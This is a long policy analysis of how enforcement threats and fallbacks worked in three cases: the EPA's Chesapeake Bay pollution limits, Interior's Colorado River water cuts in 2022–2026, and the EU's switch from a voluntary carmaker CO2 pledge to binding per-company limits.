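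EPA penalized Pennsylvania once, in 2015, when it withheld federal grants for water projects after closer oversight had failed to speed up the state's cleanup. Governor Tom Wolf's administration drew up a new strategy that called for inspecting all 33,000 farms in the state's part of the watershed, and EPA released the money in 2016. The strategy didn't speed up the cleanup either. The state's environmental department blamed a lack of money and inspectors, Mueller reports, and EPA took no further action.

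The state responded to the penalty within months, but with another plan. EPA might have kept more leverage by releasing the money in stages as the inspections took place. Withholding grants is also an awkward penalty because it takes money from a state that is already short of funds for water projects.

Pennsylvania missed its 2017 targets for all three pollutants, and missed the nitrogen target by more than 17 million pounds. Delaware, Maryland and New York also missed their nitrogen targets. EPA called for enhanced oversight and told the states to address these shortfalls in their third and final plans.

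In its April 2019 draft of that plan, Pennsylvania acknowledged that it would achieve only 73 per cent of the required nitrogen reduction, that it was more than $275 million a year short of the funding it needed, and that EPA might impose backstop measures as a result. In the final version, the state promised about three-quarters of the reduction, with a funding gap of nearly $324 million a year, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Final Countdown*. New York promised only 61 per cent of its nitrogen reduction in its final plan.

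Neither state seems to have expected much of a penalty, and EPA imposed none. It offered both states money and technical help, and suggested that Pennsylvania "may" want to set milestones that would reach the full nitrogen target. In 2010, EPA had imposed a backstop on New York for a plan that was much less openly deficient. Pennsylvania's funding gap suggests that the state fell short partly because it lacked the means, which a penalty would have done little to change. But its legislature could have raised the money, and had little reason to if EPA would accept a plan without it.

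New York later closed the gap in its plan with an amendment submitted in 2020. EPA's *Key Developments in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed* gives three purposes for the amendment: a more accurate projection of wastewater, a newer version of the pollution model, and an exchange of phosphorus for nitrogen. All three are changes in the calculation, and while they may well be legitimate, they show how much a target can depend on the model behind it. EPA concluded in 2021 that New York would meet its goals if it carried out the amended plan in full. Pennsylvania submitted a final amended plan in July 2022. Mueller says that EPA rejected it that November, and EPA promised further assistance.

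In 2020 Maryland, Virginia, Delaware and the District of Columbia sued EPA, as did the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, a Maryland county, a watermen's association and two Virginia residents. They wanted EPA to use its powers to make Pennsylvania write an acceptable plan. They relied on a clause in the Clean Water Act under which EPA "shall ensure" that the states develop plans to restore the Bay and begin to implement them. EPA replied that the clause let it decide whether and how to act. Its administrator, Andrew Wheeler, had told a Senate committee that the limit was "not legally enforceable".

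The parties settled in July 2023, so no court decided the question. EPA agreed to inspect Pennsylvania farms, report every six months on its checks of permitted polluters, and consider using its backstop powers. It doesn't have to act even if an inspection shows that a farm is polluting a river downstream. By March 2024 EPA had cited six Pennsylvania municipalities over their storm drains and signed two consent orders without penalties, according to Mueller, but it hadn't identified any farm as a cause of impaired water. EPA published its last report under the settlement in April 2026.

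The suit shows that parties who keep their promises, or come closer to keeping them, may want the backstop used more than the enforcing body does. The downstream states had no power to penalize Pennsylvania for its delay, though they bore much of the damage. They could only sue EPA, which had that power but didn't want to use it, or sue Pennsylvania directly in the Supreme Court, which Mueller considers hopeless.

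### Farms outside the permit system

EPA has much more power over a treatment plant than over a farm. A plant discharges through a pipe, and its permit sets enforceable limits. But by 2021 the states were counting on farms for about 94 per cent of the nitrogen cuts they still had to make. Of the 33,000 farms in Pennsylvania's part of the watershed, fewer than 400 need a discharge permit.

If Pennsylvania's farms miss their target, EPA can demand deeper cuts from the state's treatment plants. A town that has already upgraded its sewage works would have to pay for another upgrade because farmers upstream haven't fenced their streams, while the farmers would pay nothing. The plants can't make up the whole shortfall, because they have already made most of the possible improvements. Tighter permits might still influence farmers indirectly if angry towns pressed the state to regulate farms, and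 the wastewater organizations that defended the limit in court clearly understood their stake in it. But such pressure would be slow and uncertain to work.

EPA also has some direct power over farms. It can require a smaller livestock operation to get a permit, but only after inspecting the farm and finding that it contributes significantly to pollution. For the smallest operations, it must also show that the waste reaches the water through a ditch or similar channel, or that the animals come into direct contact with the water. Inspecting tens of thousands of farms would take years. In 2024, Mueller found no record of EPA requiring a permit from a small livestock operation in this way anywhere in the Bay watershed.

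EPA could also take the permit system away from Pennsylvania. Mueller argues that it has grounds to, because a state law prevents the state's environmental department from requiring stream fencing in any permit, which he says violates federal rules. Losing the system would be a severe penalty for the state, but EPA would presumably have to run it instead. Mueller also suspects that politics holds EPA back, since Pennsylvania has 19 electoral votes and often decides presidential elections. He offers no direct evidence, but this would help explain EPA's reluctance under presidents of both parties.

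In the absence of permits, the states have mostly relied on paying farmers to take steps such as planting trees along streams and putting up fences. Only about 8.5 per cent of Pennsylvania farms applied to the main federal programmes in 2020. Mueller concludes that money is not the main obstacle, but he also reports that between 70 and 80 per cent of applications went unfunded from 2010 to 2020, which might discourage farmers from applying. The Bay Program's scientific advisers gave his view better support in 2023, when they concluded that more money for the existing programmes was unlikely to produce the intended cuts in pollution.

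### What the states had achieved by 2025

By 2025 the seven jurisdictions together had met 100 per cent of their goal for reducing sediment, 90 per cent for phosphorus and 57 per cent for nitrogen. The yearly nitrogen load had fallen from 297.1 million pounds to 252.7 million, against a target of 219.5 million. These loads are estimates from a model that credits the states for the measures they report, not direct measurements of the Bay.

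The sediment target was probably the easiest. Even the 2010 plans, which together exceeded the nitrogen target by 2 per cent, were 4 per cent below the upper end of the range for sediment. Nitrogen is a much clearer failure. After sixteen years the states had made 57 per cent of the cut, when they should have had measures in place for 60 per cent by 2017. The delay is clear, although the partners have revised the targets since then and the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

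Wastewater plants accounted for 64 per cent of the nitrogen cut, or about 28 million pounds. All other sources together cut about 16 million pounds, roughly a million a year since 2009. Another 33 million pounds still have to be cut. If the plants can cut little more and the other sources continue at the same pace, the Bay will reach its nitrogen target in the late 2050s.

Maryland's 2010 plan was firmer than any of Pennsylvania's about where the money would come from. It aimed for 70 per cent of the cuts by 2017 and all of them by 2020, five years ahead of the deadline. The state promised to restructure a dedicated fee to pay for upgrades at 67 large public treatment plants. If the legislature refused, the state would pay only part of the cost and local governments would have to pay the rest. Maryland also promised to seek a law requiring local stormwater charges if towns hadn't started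 on them by 2012.

Maryland and Pennsylvania look less different on farms. Maryland missed its 2017 nitrogen goal. In 2022 the Chesapeake Bay Foundation judged Maryland "in danger of being off track" on nitrogen from farms, and off track on phosphorus from farms and on urban stormwater. Pennsylvania was off track on all three.

The comparison is weak evidence about whether the backstop worked, because Maryland had its own reasons to comply. Its seafood industry and tourism depend on the Bay, while a Pennsylvania legislator who votes for a costly farm rule helps people in another state. West Virginia complicates this explanation, because Mueller names it as the only jurisdiction meeting its obligations even though, like Pennsylvania, it has no shoreline on the Bay. But its nitrogen allowance was only about 3 per cent of the total, and EPA had increased it in 2010 in exchange for phosphorus.

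### Did the milestones work?

On a favourable reading, the milestones produced real cuts in pollution. The states made much more progress after 2010 than under the earlier agreements, and the Bay shows some improvement. According to CBS News' *Trump administration repeals order coordinating Chesapeake Bay cleanup and restoration*, researchers projected that the 2026 dead zone would be among the smallest since 1985, about 31 per cent below the long-term average. However, the size of the dead zone in any one year depends heavily on the weather, and only 28 per cent of the Bay met its water quality standards in 2018–2020.

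The states' two-year milestones may also deserve less credit than the treatment plants' permits. Federal rules require each plant's permit to be consistent with the pollution limit. If a plant needs more than a year to comply, its permit documents must include interim dates no more than a year apart. The plants therefore had their own milestones, backed by enforceable permits. Most of the nitrogen cuts came from these plants. It helped that upgrading a plant is a well-understood engineering job and that states such as Maryland had a way of paying for it.

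Mueller favours the less flattering explanation, that EPA let the hard part of the cleanup slip because it didn't use its backstops. The timing supports him. States improved their plans when EPA threatened them in 2010, and Pennsylvania produced a new strategy when it lost its grants in 2015. After EPA stopped imposing penalties, two states submitted plans that openly fell short. But the pressure in 2010 and 2015 mostly produced better plans, and EPA's powers over farms were too weak or too laborious to promise quick results. If EPA had tightened the treatment plants' permits in 2019, it might have got some further cuts from the plants but still very little from the farms.

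The evidence fits both readings reasonably well, because each describes a different part of the pollution. The framework exposed failure early. It was clear by 2018, with seven years left, that Pennsylvania was far behind. Of the conditions for compliance, the framework most clearly lacked an enforcer that would lose less by acting than by waiting. EPA never seriously threatened farmers with permit requirements, so nobody knows how they would have responded.

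### New deadlines and the repeal of the executive order

The partners revised their agreement in 2025 and set new dates of 2030 and 2040. The later date gives the states another fifteen years, the same length as the original period from 2010 to 2025. EPA's list of developments since 2019 consists largely of evaluations, grants and reports under the settlement, and includes no backstop action against any state.

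The milestones have also become looser. For 2026 and 2027, EPA (2025) expects each state to describe its main planned actions, such as new programmes or regulations, in one to three pages. Numerical targets are optional. The states don't have to report on their progress in 2027, and in February 2028 each will submit a fact sheet of one or two pages. In effect, procedural milestones have replaced outcome milestones as the minimum a state must offer. EPA will still estimate each state's pollution every year and compare it with the long-term targets, so a state that falls behind can't easily hide it.

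In September 2026 President Trump repealed Executive Order 13508. His administration said that the order had been unclear and that localities had wrongly relied on it to impose stormwater fees, or "rain taxes", of up to hundreds of dollars a year. Maryland had promised charges of this kind in 2010 as part of its assurance to EPA. The administration also cited the 2025 results as evidence that other programmes were working. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation replied that the repeal "dismantles a key part of the federal-state framework" behind that progress. *Chesapeake Bay Restoration Obstructed by Federal Policy Shift, Tribal Withdrawal* (Azhar, 2026) reports that the repeal and a breakdown in relations with seven Virginia tribes have raised questions about the partnership's future.

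The repeal doesn't by itself cancel the pollution limit or any of the eight federal actions, which are based on the Clean Water Act. EPA can still object to a weak permit or withhold a grant. But the states had reason to doubt that it would do so even while the order was in force, and they have more reason to doubt it now.

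## The Colorado River, 2022 to 2026

EPA could threaten Pennsylvania but had little direct control over its farms. On the Colorado River, the federal agency that threatens cuts also operates the dams, so it can make the cuts itself by releasing less water. Between 2022 and 2026 it twice threatened cuts to push seven states towards an agreement. The first time, three of the states offered a temporary deal in exchange for a lot of federal money. The second time, the talks failed and the government imposed its own rules.

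### Seven states and two reservoirs

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. In 1922, the seven states signed a compact that allocated more water than the river now carries. The river's flow has dropped to barely two-thirds of its twentieth-century average of about 15 million acre-feet a year, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona joins Nevada's lawsuit vs. US over Colorado River cuts*. An *acre-foot* is the amount of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, and it supplies about three households for a year.

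Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the upper basin, and Arizona, California and Nevada form the lower basin. Water from the upper basin collects in Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, then flows to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Interior Department, runs both dams. In a normal year the lower basin may use 7.5 million acre-feet, of which California gets 4.4 million, Arizona 2.8 million and Nevada 0.3 million.

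In a shortage, some users lose their water before others. The Central Arizona Project, a canal that serves Phoenix and Tucson, ranks behind California. Arizona accepted this in 1968 to get Congress to approve the canal. Within California, the farms of the Imperial Irrigation District have stronger rights than the Metropolitan Water District, which supplies 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego.

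### Cuts tied to the level of Lake Mead

Guidelines that Interior adopted in 2007 tied water cuts in the lower basin to the level of Lake Mead. Each August, Reclamation projected the lake's level on 1 January. If the projection was 1,075 feet above sea level or lower, Arizona and Nevada together lost 333,000 acre-feet the following year. The cut rose in steps to 500,000 acre-feet below 1,025 feet. A 2019 drought plan added cuts starting at 1,090 feet and included California from 1,045 feet down. At the lowest levels, the three states lost a combined 1.1 million acre-feet a year under the guidelines and the plan.

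This was close to an automatic backstop. Reclamation didn't have to decide whether anyone had behaved badly, and a water manager could predict the cut from the forecast. For 2026 the schedule cut Arizona's share by 18 per cent and Nevada's by 7 per cent, and didn't cut California's, according to Particle.news' *Bureau Orders Third Year of Colorado River Cuts*.

The cuts took effect on schedule but were too small. The Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026) puts evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead at about 1.3 million acre-feet a year, more than the deepest cut on the schedule. The cuts were also tied to the lake's level, so the largest would begin only once most of the stored water was gone. By August 2026, Lake Mead and Lake Powell together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963.

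### The first round: a deadline, two threats and a payment

In June 2022 Reclamation's commissioner, Camille Touton, told a Senate committee that the basin had to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet in 2023. She gave the states 60 days to work out how, and said Reclamation would act if they didn't. The upper basin states replied with a plan, without specifying how much water they would save. The deadline passed in August without a deal, and Reclamation imposed only the cuts the existing schedule required.

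Reclamation faced few short-term consequences for letting the deadline pass. The 2007 guidelines ran until 2026, so the dams still had operating rules, and changing those rules early meant a long environmental review and probably a lawsuit. The states could work out that Reclamation had these reasons not to act.

The threat became more specific in April 2023, when Interior published two options for imposing cuts. One followed the order of legal priority, which would have cut the Central Arizona Project's water the most. The other spread the additional cuts across lower basin users by equal percentages, which would have taken water from California's senior farm districts. Interior didn't say which it preferred, so Arizona and California both had good reason to fear its decision.

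In May 2023 the three lower basin states offered to save 3 million acre-feet of water by the end of 2026. The federal government would pay about $1.2 billion for 2.3 million of it, or a little over $500 per acre-foot. Interior adopted the plan in 2024, and Certrec, which advises power companies on regulation, also puts the expected savings at 3 million acre-feet or more. Three million acre-feet over four years averages 750,000 a year, well under half the lowest figure Touton had asked for.

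It's hard to say how much of this was due to the threat. The winter of 2022–2023 was very snowy, which made a smaller offer acceptable, and Congress had just provided $4 billion for drought relief. Becker reports in *Federal Colorado River plan leaves states guessing every two years* that the Imperial district alone agreed to save water in exchange for more than half a billion dollars. Its growers stopped irrigating alfalfa and other forage crops for weeks at a time, which the district says raised Lake Mead by more than 12 feet. The threat probably got the states to negotiate, but the farms would have had much less reason to sign without the money.

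### The second round: missed deadlines

The 2007 guidelines and the 2019 plan were due to expire in 2026, so the seven states needed a longer-lasting agreement. Interior set deadlines of mid-November 2025 and mid-February 2026, and the states missed both.

In January 2026, between the two deadlines, Interior published a draft with several options. It didn't choose one because it hoped the states would still agree. One option, designed for use without any new agreement, would have cut the lower basin's supply by up to 1.48 million acre-feet, according to Native News Online's *Feds release draft long term plans for Colorado River management*.

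Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called the seven governors together several times, without success. In May the lower basin states proposed cuts of their own for 2027 and 2028. According to *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona* (Snider, 2026), some of these depended on federal funding. The upper basin states offered no new mandatory cuts. They argued that they already use less in dry years, because less snow melts into their streams, and that they still have to send a fixed amount of water downstream. In June, Reclamation announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states couldn't agree.

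This time Interior had to act, because the old rules for the dams expired on 30 September and it has to release some amount of water every day, so it needed new rules on 1 October. That made its threat more believable than in 2022, though Interior still had to choose where the cuts would fall.

### What Interior decided in August 2026

On 21 August Interior issued a framework for 2027 to 2036 and a first set of operating rules for 2027 and 2028. The framework lets Interior cut the lower basin's supply by up to 3 million acre-feet a year, or 40 per cent. But a research paper reposted in Coyote Gulch's *The Colorado River water supply crisis in a few graphs* (2026) notes wording that seems to allow larger cuts in extraordinary circumstances, after consultation. Interior expects to set the actual cuts every two years.

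The Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) cuts the lower basin's supply by 1.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028. If the three states sign an agreement among themselves, they divide the cut as follows, in acre-feet a year.

| State | Normal share | Cut | Cut as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27 |
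| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10 |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17 |

The three states would also save another 700,000 acre-feet in total between 2026 and 2028 through voluntary agreements with water users.

The overall cut applies even if the states don't sign. In that case the Secretary divides it "in accordance with applicable law", which favours California because its rights are senior. If California lost nothing and Nevada still gave up only 50,000 acre-feet, Arizona would lose 1.2 million acre-feet, or 43 per cent of its normal share.

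Unlike the earlier rules, the new rules also keep the lower basin's cut at 1.25 million acre-feet however far Lake Mead falls. If Reclamation forecasts that the lake will drop below 1,010 feet within a year, Interior must consult the states and tribes about what to do next, but the cut does not automatically increase.

A formula still largely determines releases from Lake Powell. Reclamation reduces the yearly release from a long-standing objective of 8.23 million acre-feet to as little as 6 million to keep the lake above 3,510 feet. Below 3,490 feet, the dam can't generate power, and water can leave only through outlets that Interior doesn't trust for long-term use. Interior has no similarly precise rule for the next round of cuts in the lower basin, which remains a matter for discussion.

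### Why the upper basin gave up so little

Interior required no cuts from the upper basin. Its power is weaker there because many farmers take water straight from the river or its tributaries without a contract with Reclamation. Large users in the lower basin, such as the Central Arizona Project and Metropolitan, have contracts with Reclamation for their water.

Others think Interior could do more. Bruce Babbitt, a former Interior secretary and governor of Arizona, argues that the department could use the federal reservoirs upstream of Lake Powell to put pressure on the upper basin. Interior already uses these reservoirs to some extent. In spring 2026, it decided to release an extra 660,000 to 1 million acre-feet of water from one of them, Flaming Gorge, to support Lake Powell's water level. But releasing water from a reservoir doesn't require any farm or city in the upper basin to use less.

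The upper basin would face no mandatory cuts if the talks failed, and it conceded almost nothing, as bargaining theory predicts for a party in that position. The lower basin, which expected to bear the cuts anyway, made a detailed offer that Interior largely adopted.

The main threat to the upper basin was a lawsuit in which the lower basin could claim that too little water was coming downstream to satisfy the 1922 compact. The case would probably go to the Supreme Court and could last a decade or more, and both sides risked losing. A penalty that uncertain and distant is unlikely to persuade a governor to cut farmers' water next year.

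There are other explanations for the deadlock. Elizabeth Koebele, a political scientist whom Becker interviewed, points to weak federal leadership and worn-out relationships among the negotiators. The upper basin may also sincerely believe it has done its part. Colorado's negotiator, Becky Mitchell, wrote that the reservoirs wouldn't be in crisis if the lower basin had lived within its means. And the lower basin had already proposed new rules in 2024, before it knew what Interior would impose, so the threat can't explain its whole offer. The one-sided fallback still seems the best single explanation, because it accounts for both the failure to agree and which side moved.

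It may also have discouraged Arizona from preparing openly for shortages. Since the 1990s the state has stored spare river water underground for use in shortages. In November 2026 the Central Arizona Project approved a scheme that lets utilities leave river water in Lake Mead and use the stored water instead. KJZZ's *To deal with Colorado River cuts, some Arizona utilities will get water* (2026) reports that Brenda Burman, who runs the project, acknowledged "fears in the past" about showing what Arizona could do. Some officials worried that other states and the federal government would conclude that Arizona could withstand big cuts. A party that expects to take losses has a reason to hide how much it can absorb, which makes it harder to divide the losses sensibly.

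### Nevada goes to court

Nevada sued on 24 August, three days after the decision. Under the two-year rules, it would lose 50,000 acre-feet a year if the three states reached agreement, but the ten-year framework could eventually cut up to 213,556 acre-feet from its allocation of 300,000, according to Heath (2026), in *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*. The river supplies 90 per cent of the water in the Las Vegas Valley. Nevada argues that federal environmental law required Interior to study the harm such cuts would do and that Interior failed to do so. It wants the plan redone.

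Arizona moved to join the case on 16 October. Its governor, Katie Hobbs, accused the federal government of refusing to hold the upper basin accountable for the water it owes. But Arizona isn't challenging the cuts for 2027 and 2028, and says completing the three-state agreement remains its priority. It also hasn't filed the much larger suit over the compact, though its chief negotiator, Tom Buschatzke, says that is still an option.

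The suit is partly an attempt to change the fallback. If a court ordered Interior to start again, the lower basin might get a plan that put some of the burden on the upper basin too, and the upper basin would have a reason to bargain. Tom Romero, a law professor at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, suggests in ABC15's *How Nevada lawsuit could impact Arizona’s Colorado River water cuts* that Nevada may have sued to bring the states back to negotiations. Legal scholars differ on the strength of the case. Mark Squillace of the University of Colorado thinks a court could find it arbitrary to place the whole burden on one basin, but he is unsure how judges would read a compact written for a much fuller river.

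The new rules for Lake Powell took effect on 1 October, and so far the suit hasn't brought the upper basin back with a better offer. The suit may even have slowed the talks among the lower basin states. John Berggren, a water policy expert quoted in Wyoming Public Media's *New Colorado River rules start Oct. 1, but questions linger*, said that people first wanted to see how the federal government would respond.

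### The three-state agreement stalls in California

Arizona needs the three-state agreement much more than California does, because without it Arizona bears most of the cut. California still offered 440,000 acre-feet a year, though it would have offered very little if fallbacks fully determined bargains.

The rules for storing water may explain part of this. Under the Intentionally Created Surplus programme, water agencies can leave water they save in Lake Mead and collect it later. If the three states don't sign, agencies can't add new savings to these accounts after 31 December 2026. California has the most to lose because its agencies have the highest limits of the three states. They may store up to 400,000 acre-feet a year and hold 2 million in total. The fallback would therefore hurt California in a way that the cuts themselves don't. California may also have wanted to keep Arizona as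 an ally against the upper basin.

California's negotiators made the offer before settling which agencies would provide the water. Bill Hasencamp, who manages Metropolitan's river supplies, said that the state's river board "got ahead of its contractors", according to KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks*. Metropolitan had expected to supply half of the 440,000 acre-feet and offered to pay the farm agencies to supply the other half, but they didn't accept.

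Imperial's position resembles the upper basin's. It has strong legal rights, so it loses little if a deal fails and can wait for others to make the cuts. Its managers disagree, pointing to the water they have already saved and to a programme that could save about 160,000 acre-feet in 2026. They also say that new programmes would reduce irrigation runoff into the Salton Sea, a large lake nearby, and so need environmental permits that would take at least a year to negotiate. The federal money that paid for the earlier savings is running out.

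By early December the states had sent the federal government a draft that still included California's full 440,000 acre-feet. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reports that Imperial isn't part of the agreement, so Metropolitan will probably have to cover most or all of that amount, and its board hasn't approved this. The deal also needs approval from Arizona's legislature, the only one in the seven states that can block such an agreement.

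The deadline is 1 January 2027, when the new cuts to deliveries from Lake Mead begin, but it already looks flexible. Buschatzke says the states could finish the details afterwards if everyone has agreed in principle by then, and Hasencamp sees no harm in signing in mid-January. A two-week delay is reasonable, since agencies often change their delivery plans during the year. But if the federal government is willing to wait, Imperial and Metropolitan have less reason to settle before the new year.

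### A managed river without a settlement

The fallback did keep operating rules in place for the river. Interior replaced the expiring rules in time, and it can cut deliveries to the lower basin without the states' consent. The cut of 1.25 million acre-feet is larger than any on the old schedules, and it applies in both years whether or not the three states sign. The fallback worked better than EPA's backstops in the Chesapeake, largely because Interior already had the power it needed and had to use it.

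But the seven states still haven't agreed on how to share a smaller river. Snider describes Interior's approach as breaking the fight into smaller pieces without resolving any of the basic disputes. The two-year rules also make planning harder. Hasencamp says Metropolitan can deal with a cut, but not with the prospect of another one every two years, because new water projects take decades and cost billions of dollars. Short-term rules may also encourage delay, since a state can hold out until the next round in the hope of a wet winter. Many officials hope the current El Niño will bring one.

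A fallback that hurt both basins might have produced a better result. A similar threat seems to have helped in 2023, when Arizona and California each stood to lose under one of the options, although federal money and a snowy winter helped too. To threaten the upper basin in the same way, Interior would have had to rely on powers that a court might rule it doesn't have. It could also have offered the upper basin something in return for cuts, but that would have been harder than in 2023 because less federal money was available.

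Duhownik reports in *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts* that the lower basin could face talks about deeper cuts as early as June 2027 if Lake Powell keeps falling. Interior must start work on the next set of rules by 1 October 2027. Unless a court or Congress has changed the law by then, the upper basin will again have little to lose if the talks fail.

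## European carmakers' emissions agreement and the law that replaced it

The Interior Department could cut Colorado River deliveries without anyone's agreement because it runs the dams. The European Commission wanted cleaner cars in the 1990s but could not impose limits on carmakers by itself. It can propose laws, but member governments and the European Parliament have to pass them. So it accepted a promise from the industry and threatened to propose a law if the promise failed. The industry did not keep its promise, and the EU replaced it with a law that set a target for each company and charged those that missed it.

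### The 1998 agreement

The EU wanted to cut average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from new cars to 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA), whose members included BMW, Fiat, Ford, Renault and Volkswagen, promised 140 grams by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 average of 185 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations made similar promises for 2009. Members of the three associations together sold about 90 per cent of the EU's new cars, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a summary of the agreements.

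The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) sets out the terms. The 140-gram target was collective. Members would also "make every effort" to reach an average of 165 to 170 grams by 2003, and ACEA and the Commission would monitor progress together. The Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress, judged particularly against the 2003 range.

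The industry had two ways out. The Commission would not act on a failure if it was satisfied that ACEA couldn't be held accountable for the causes. The two sides would also adjust the commitment "in good faith" if its assumptions, such as those about fuel quality, turned out to be wrong.

ACEA had suggested the 2003 range because it expected emissions to fall slowly at first and faster later, as new technology went on sale. A firm with a five-year treatment plant could make the same argument in the lake example, and it isn't unreasonable. But a straight line from 185 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 passes through about 157 in 2003, so the range was 8 to 13 grams looser than steady progress would require. ACEA's fleet was already within the range in 2000, the year after the Commission endorsed it.

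### A milestone met by a route that ran out

In 2003 the average new car from ACEA's members emitted 163 grams, below the required range. The European Commission's *Monitoring of ACEA’s Commitment on CO2 Emission Reductions from Passenger Cars* (2005), written jointly with ACEA, concluded that the association had met all its obligations so far. ACEA's own data gave an average of 161 grams, down 24 grams from 1995. This figure was lower partly because ACEA's data supplier sometimes grouped similar versions of a car and used the lowest value in the group.

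Some of the cut came from a shift to diesel. In 2003, ACEA's new diesel cars averaged 154 grams and its petrol cars 171. Diesel's share of its sales had roughly doubled since 1995, to 48 per cent. If buyers had kept to the 1995 mix, the 2003 average would have been about 166 grams on ACEA's figures. The shift accounts directly for about 5 grams of the 24-gram cut, and ACEA would have met the interim target without it.

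The rest came mostly from better engines, especially diesels. Emissions from the average new diesel fell by 13.8 per cent between 1995 and 2003, against 9.5 per cent for petrol. The Commission and ACEA attributed the whole reduction "overwhelmingly" to technology, and a study by the German Aerospace Center found that nothing else had a significant influence. The disagreement with the estimate of 5 grams is partly about definitions. Many people presumably bought diesels because new fuel injection systems had made them better cars, and that is both a technical improvement and a change in the market.

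Even if every buyer in 2003 had chosen a diesel, average emissions would have been about 154 grams, still above the 140-gram target. The average ACEA car had also become 12 per cent heavier since 1995, and engines had become more powerful, which offset part of the gain in efficiency.

The slowing rate of progress was the warning sign. To reach the 2008 target, ACEA needed to cut emissions by 2.6 to 2.8 per cent a year from 2003 (or about 3 per cent, starting from the official average), but in 2003 it cut them by only 1.2 per cent. A milestone that checked only the level of emissions reflected eight years of past progress, including the easiest part, and couldn't show that the pace had dropped below half of what the next five years required.

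People close to the agreement knew this. Just Auto reported that ACEA, with the interim target already in reach, warned that further progress would be far harder and could be costly. In the review of 2003, the Japanese association and the Commission still agreed that they had "no reason to believe" the association would miss its target, but ACEA no longer wished to confirm the concluding statement from its earlier reports. An unnamed EU source later told Just Auto to expect 145 to 148 grams in 2008, and said this was common knowledge within the Commission but "politically incorrect" to say.

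Even that forecast was too optimistic, as ACEA's average in 2008 was 152.3 grams. The table gives DieselNet's figures for the three associations, in grams per kilometre.

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA (target: 140 in 2008) | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese makers (140 in 2009) | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean makers (140 in 2009) | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

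A second milestone in 2005 would have shown that ACEA was behind schedule. Steady progress from the 2003 average to the 2008 target would have brought the average down to about 154 grams by 2005, but it was actually 160.

### Why the threat of a law didn't work

Nobody had divided the 45 grams among ACEA's members. The joint reports gave an average for the association but not for each company, so a maker of heavy cars could free-ride on the makers of small ones. Even a company as large as Volkswagen, which could probably see that its own cars affected the result, had no target of its own.

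The easy milestone also weakened the threat of legislation. The Commission had said it would judge progress mainly against the 2003 range, so it had little basis for proposing a law in 2004, even though ACEA needed to cut emissions more than twice as fast as it had been to reach 140 grams. *Car Industry Failing on Climate Change Commitments*, by the environmental transport campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), argued that only unprecedented cuts could still meet that target and called for binding limits.

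The European Commission gave up on the agreement in February 2007, almost two years before the deadline. Its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) concluded that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and that a law was necessary. It noted that new cars had become significantly bigger and more powerful, while their prices had risen by less than inflation. The Commission planned to cut the average to 130 grams through engine technology, and to save another 10 grams through measures such as better tyres and more biofuel.

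The EU adopted the law in 2009, and it applied to part of each company's fleet from 2012 and to the whole fleet from 2015. A company deciding in 2003 how much to spend on cleaner engines was therefore at least nine years away from any penalty. If it discounted the future as firm B did on the lake, it would have treated a charge of 100 in 2012 as a loss of 39. The law also imposed no penalty for missing the 2008 target, so ACEA's members delayed regulation by a decade and faced no consequence except having to do the work later.

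Emissions fell much faster once a law was on the way. ACEA's average dropped by less than 3 grams between 2003 and 2006, and by almost 15 in the following three years. That fits the idea that companies respond to a threat when they believe it. But the law can't explain the whole decline, because fuel prices also surged in 2008, and DieselNet attributes part of the large drop in 2009 to the recession.

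### A target and a charge for every company

Under the 2009 regulation, each company has its own limit, which depends on the average weight of the cars it sells. This formula settled how to divide the reductions among companies, which ACEA had left open, but it gave companies less reason to build lighter cars. Companies can pool their fleets, so one above its limit can pay one below its limit to pool with it, much as firm B could pay firm A to remove phosphorus.

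A company that exceeds its limit now pays 95 euros for each gram of excess, multiplied by the number of new cars it registers. ClubAlfa's *UE, cambia il piano sul 2035* gives the example of a company that is 10 grams over the limit on a million cars:

10 grams × 95 euros × 1,000,000 cars = 950 million euros

This comes to 950 euros per car. Each gram the company cuts saves it 95 million euros, so a part that cuts 2 grams is worth fitting if it costs less than 190 euros per car. Until 2018, the penalty was 5 euros for the first gram, 15 for the second, 25 for the third and 95 for each gram after that. Under those rates, the same company would have paid 710 million euros, or 5 million if it had been only 1 gram over.

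Officials still have to verify the emissions, but they don't need a new law to collect the charge. A company that owes it must pay even if its competitors did well.

Average emissions from new cars in the EU fell below 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2013, two years before the full target applied, and reached about 120 in 2015. They then rose slightly until 2019 and fell by about 12 per cent in 2020, when a stricter target of 95 grams began to take effect. Companies seem to have timed their cuts to the dates when they would have to pay for missing a target.

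The shift to diesel, which had helped carmakers meet the 2003 milestone, also partly reversed. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had rigged its diesel cars to pass tests for pollutants other than CO2, diesel's share of new cars fell from about half to about a third in 2019. This helped push average CO2 emissions up again.

All these averages come from laboratory tests. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) estimated that cars' emissions on the road exceeded their test results by less than 10 per cent in 2001, but by about 40 per cent by 2015. The official average fell by 30 per cent over those years, but with this gap included, emissions on the road fell by only about a tenth.

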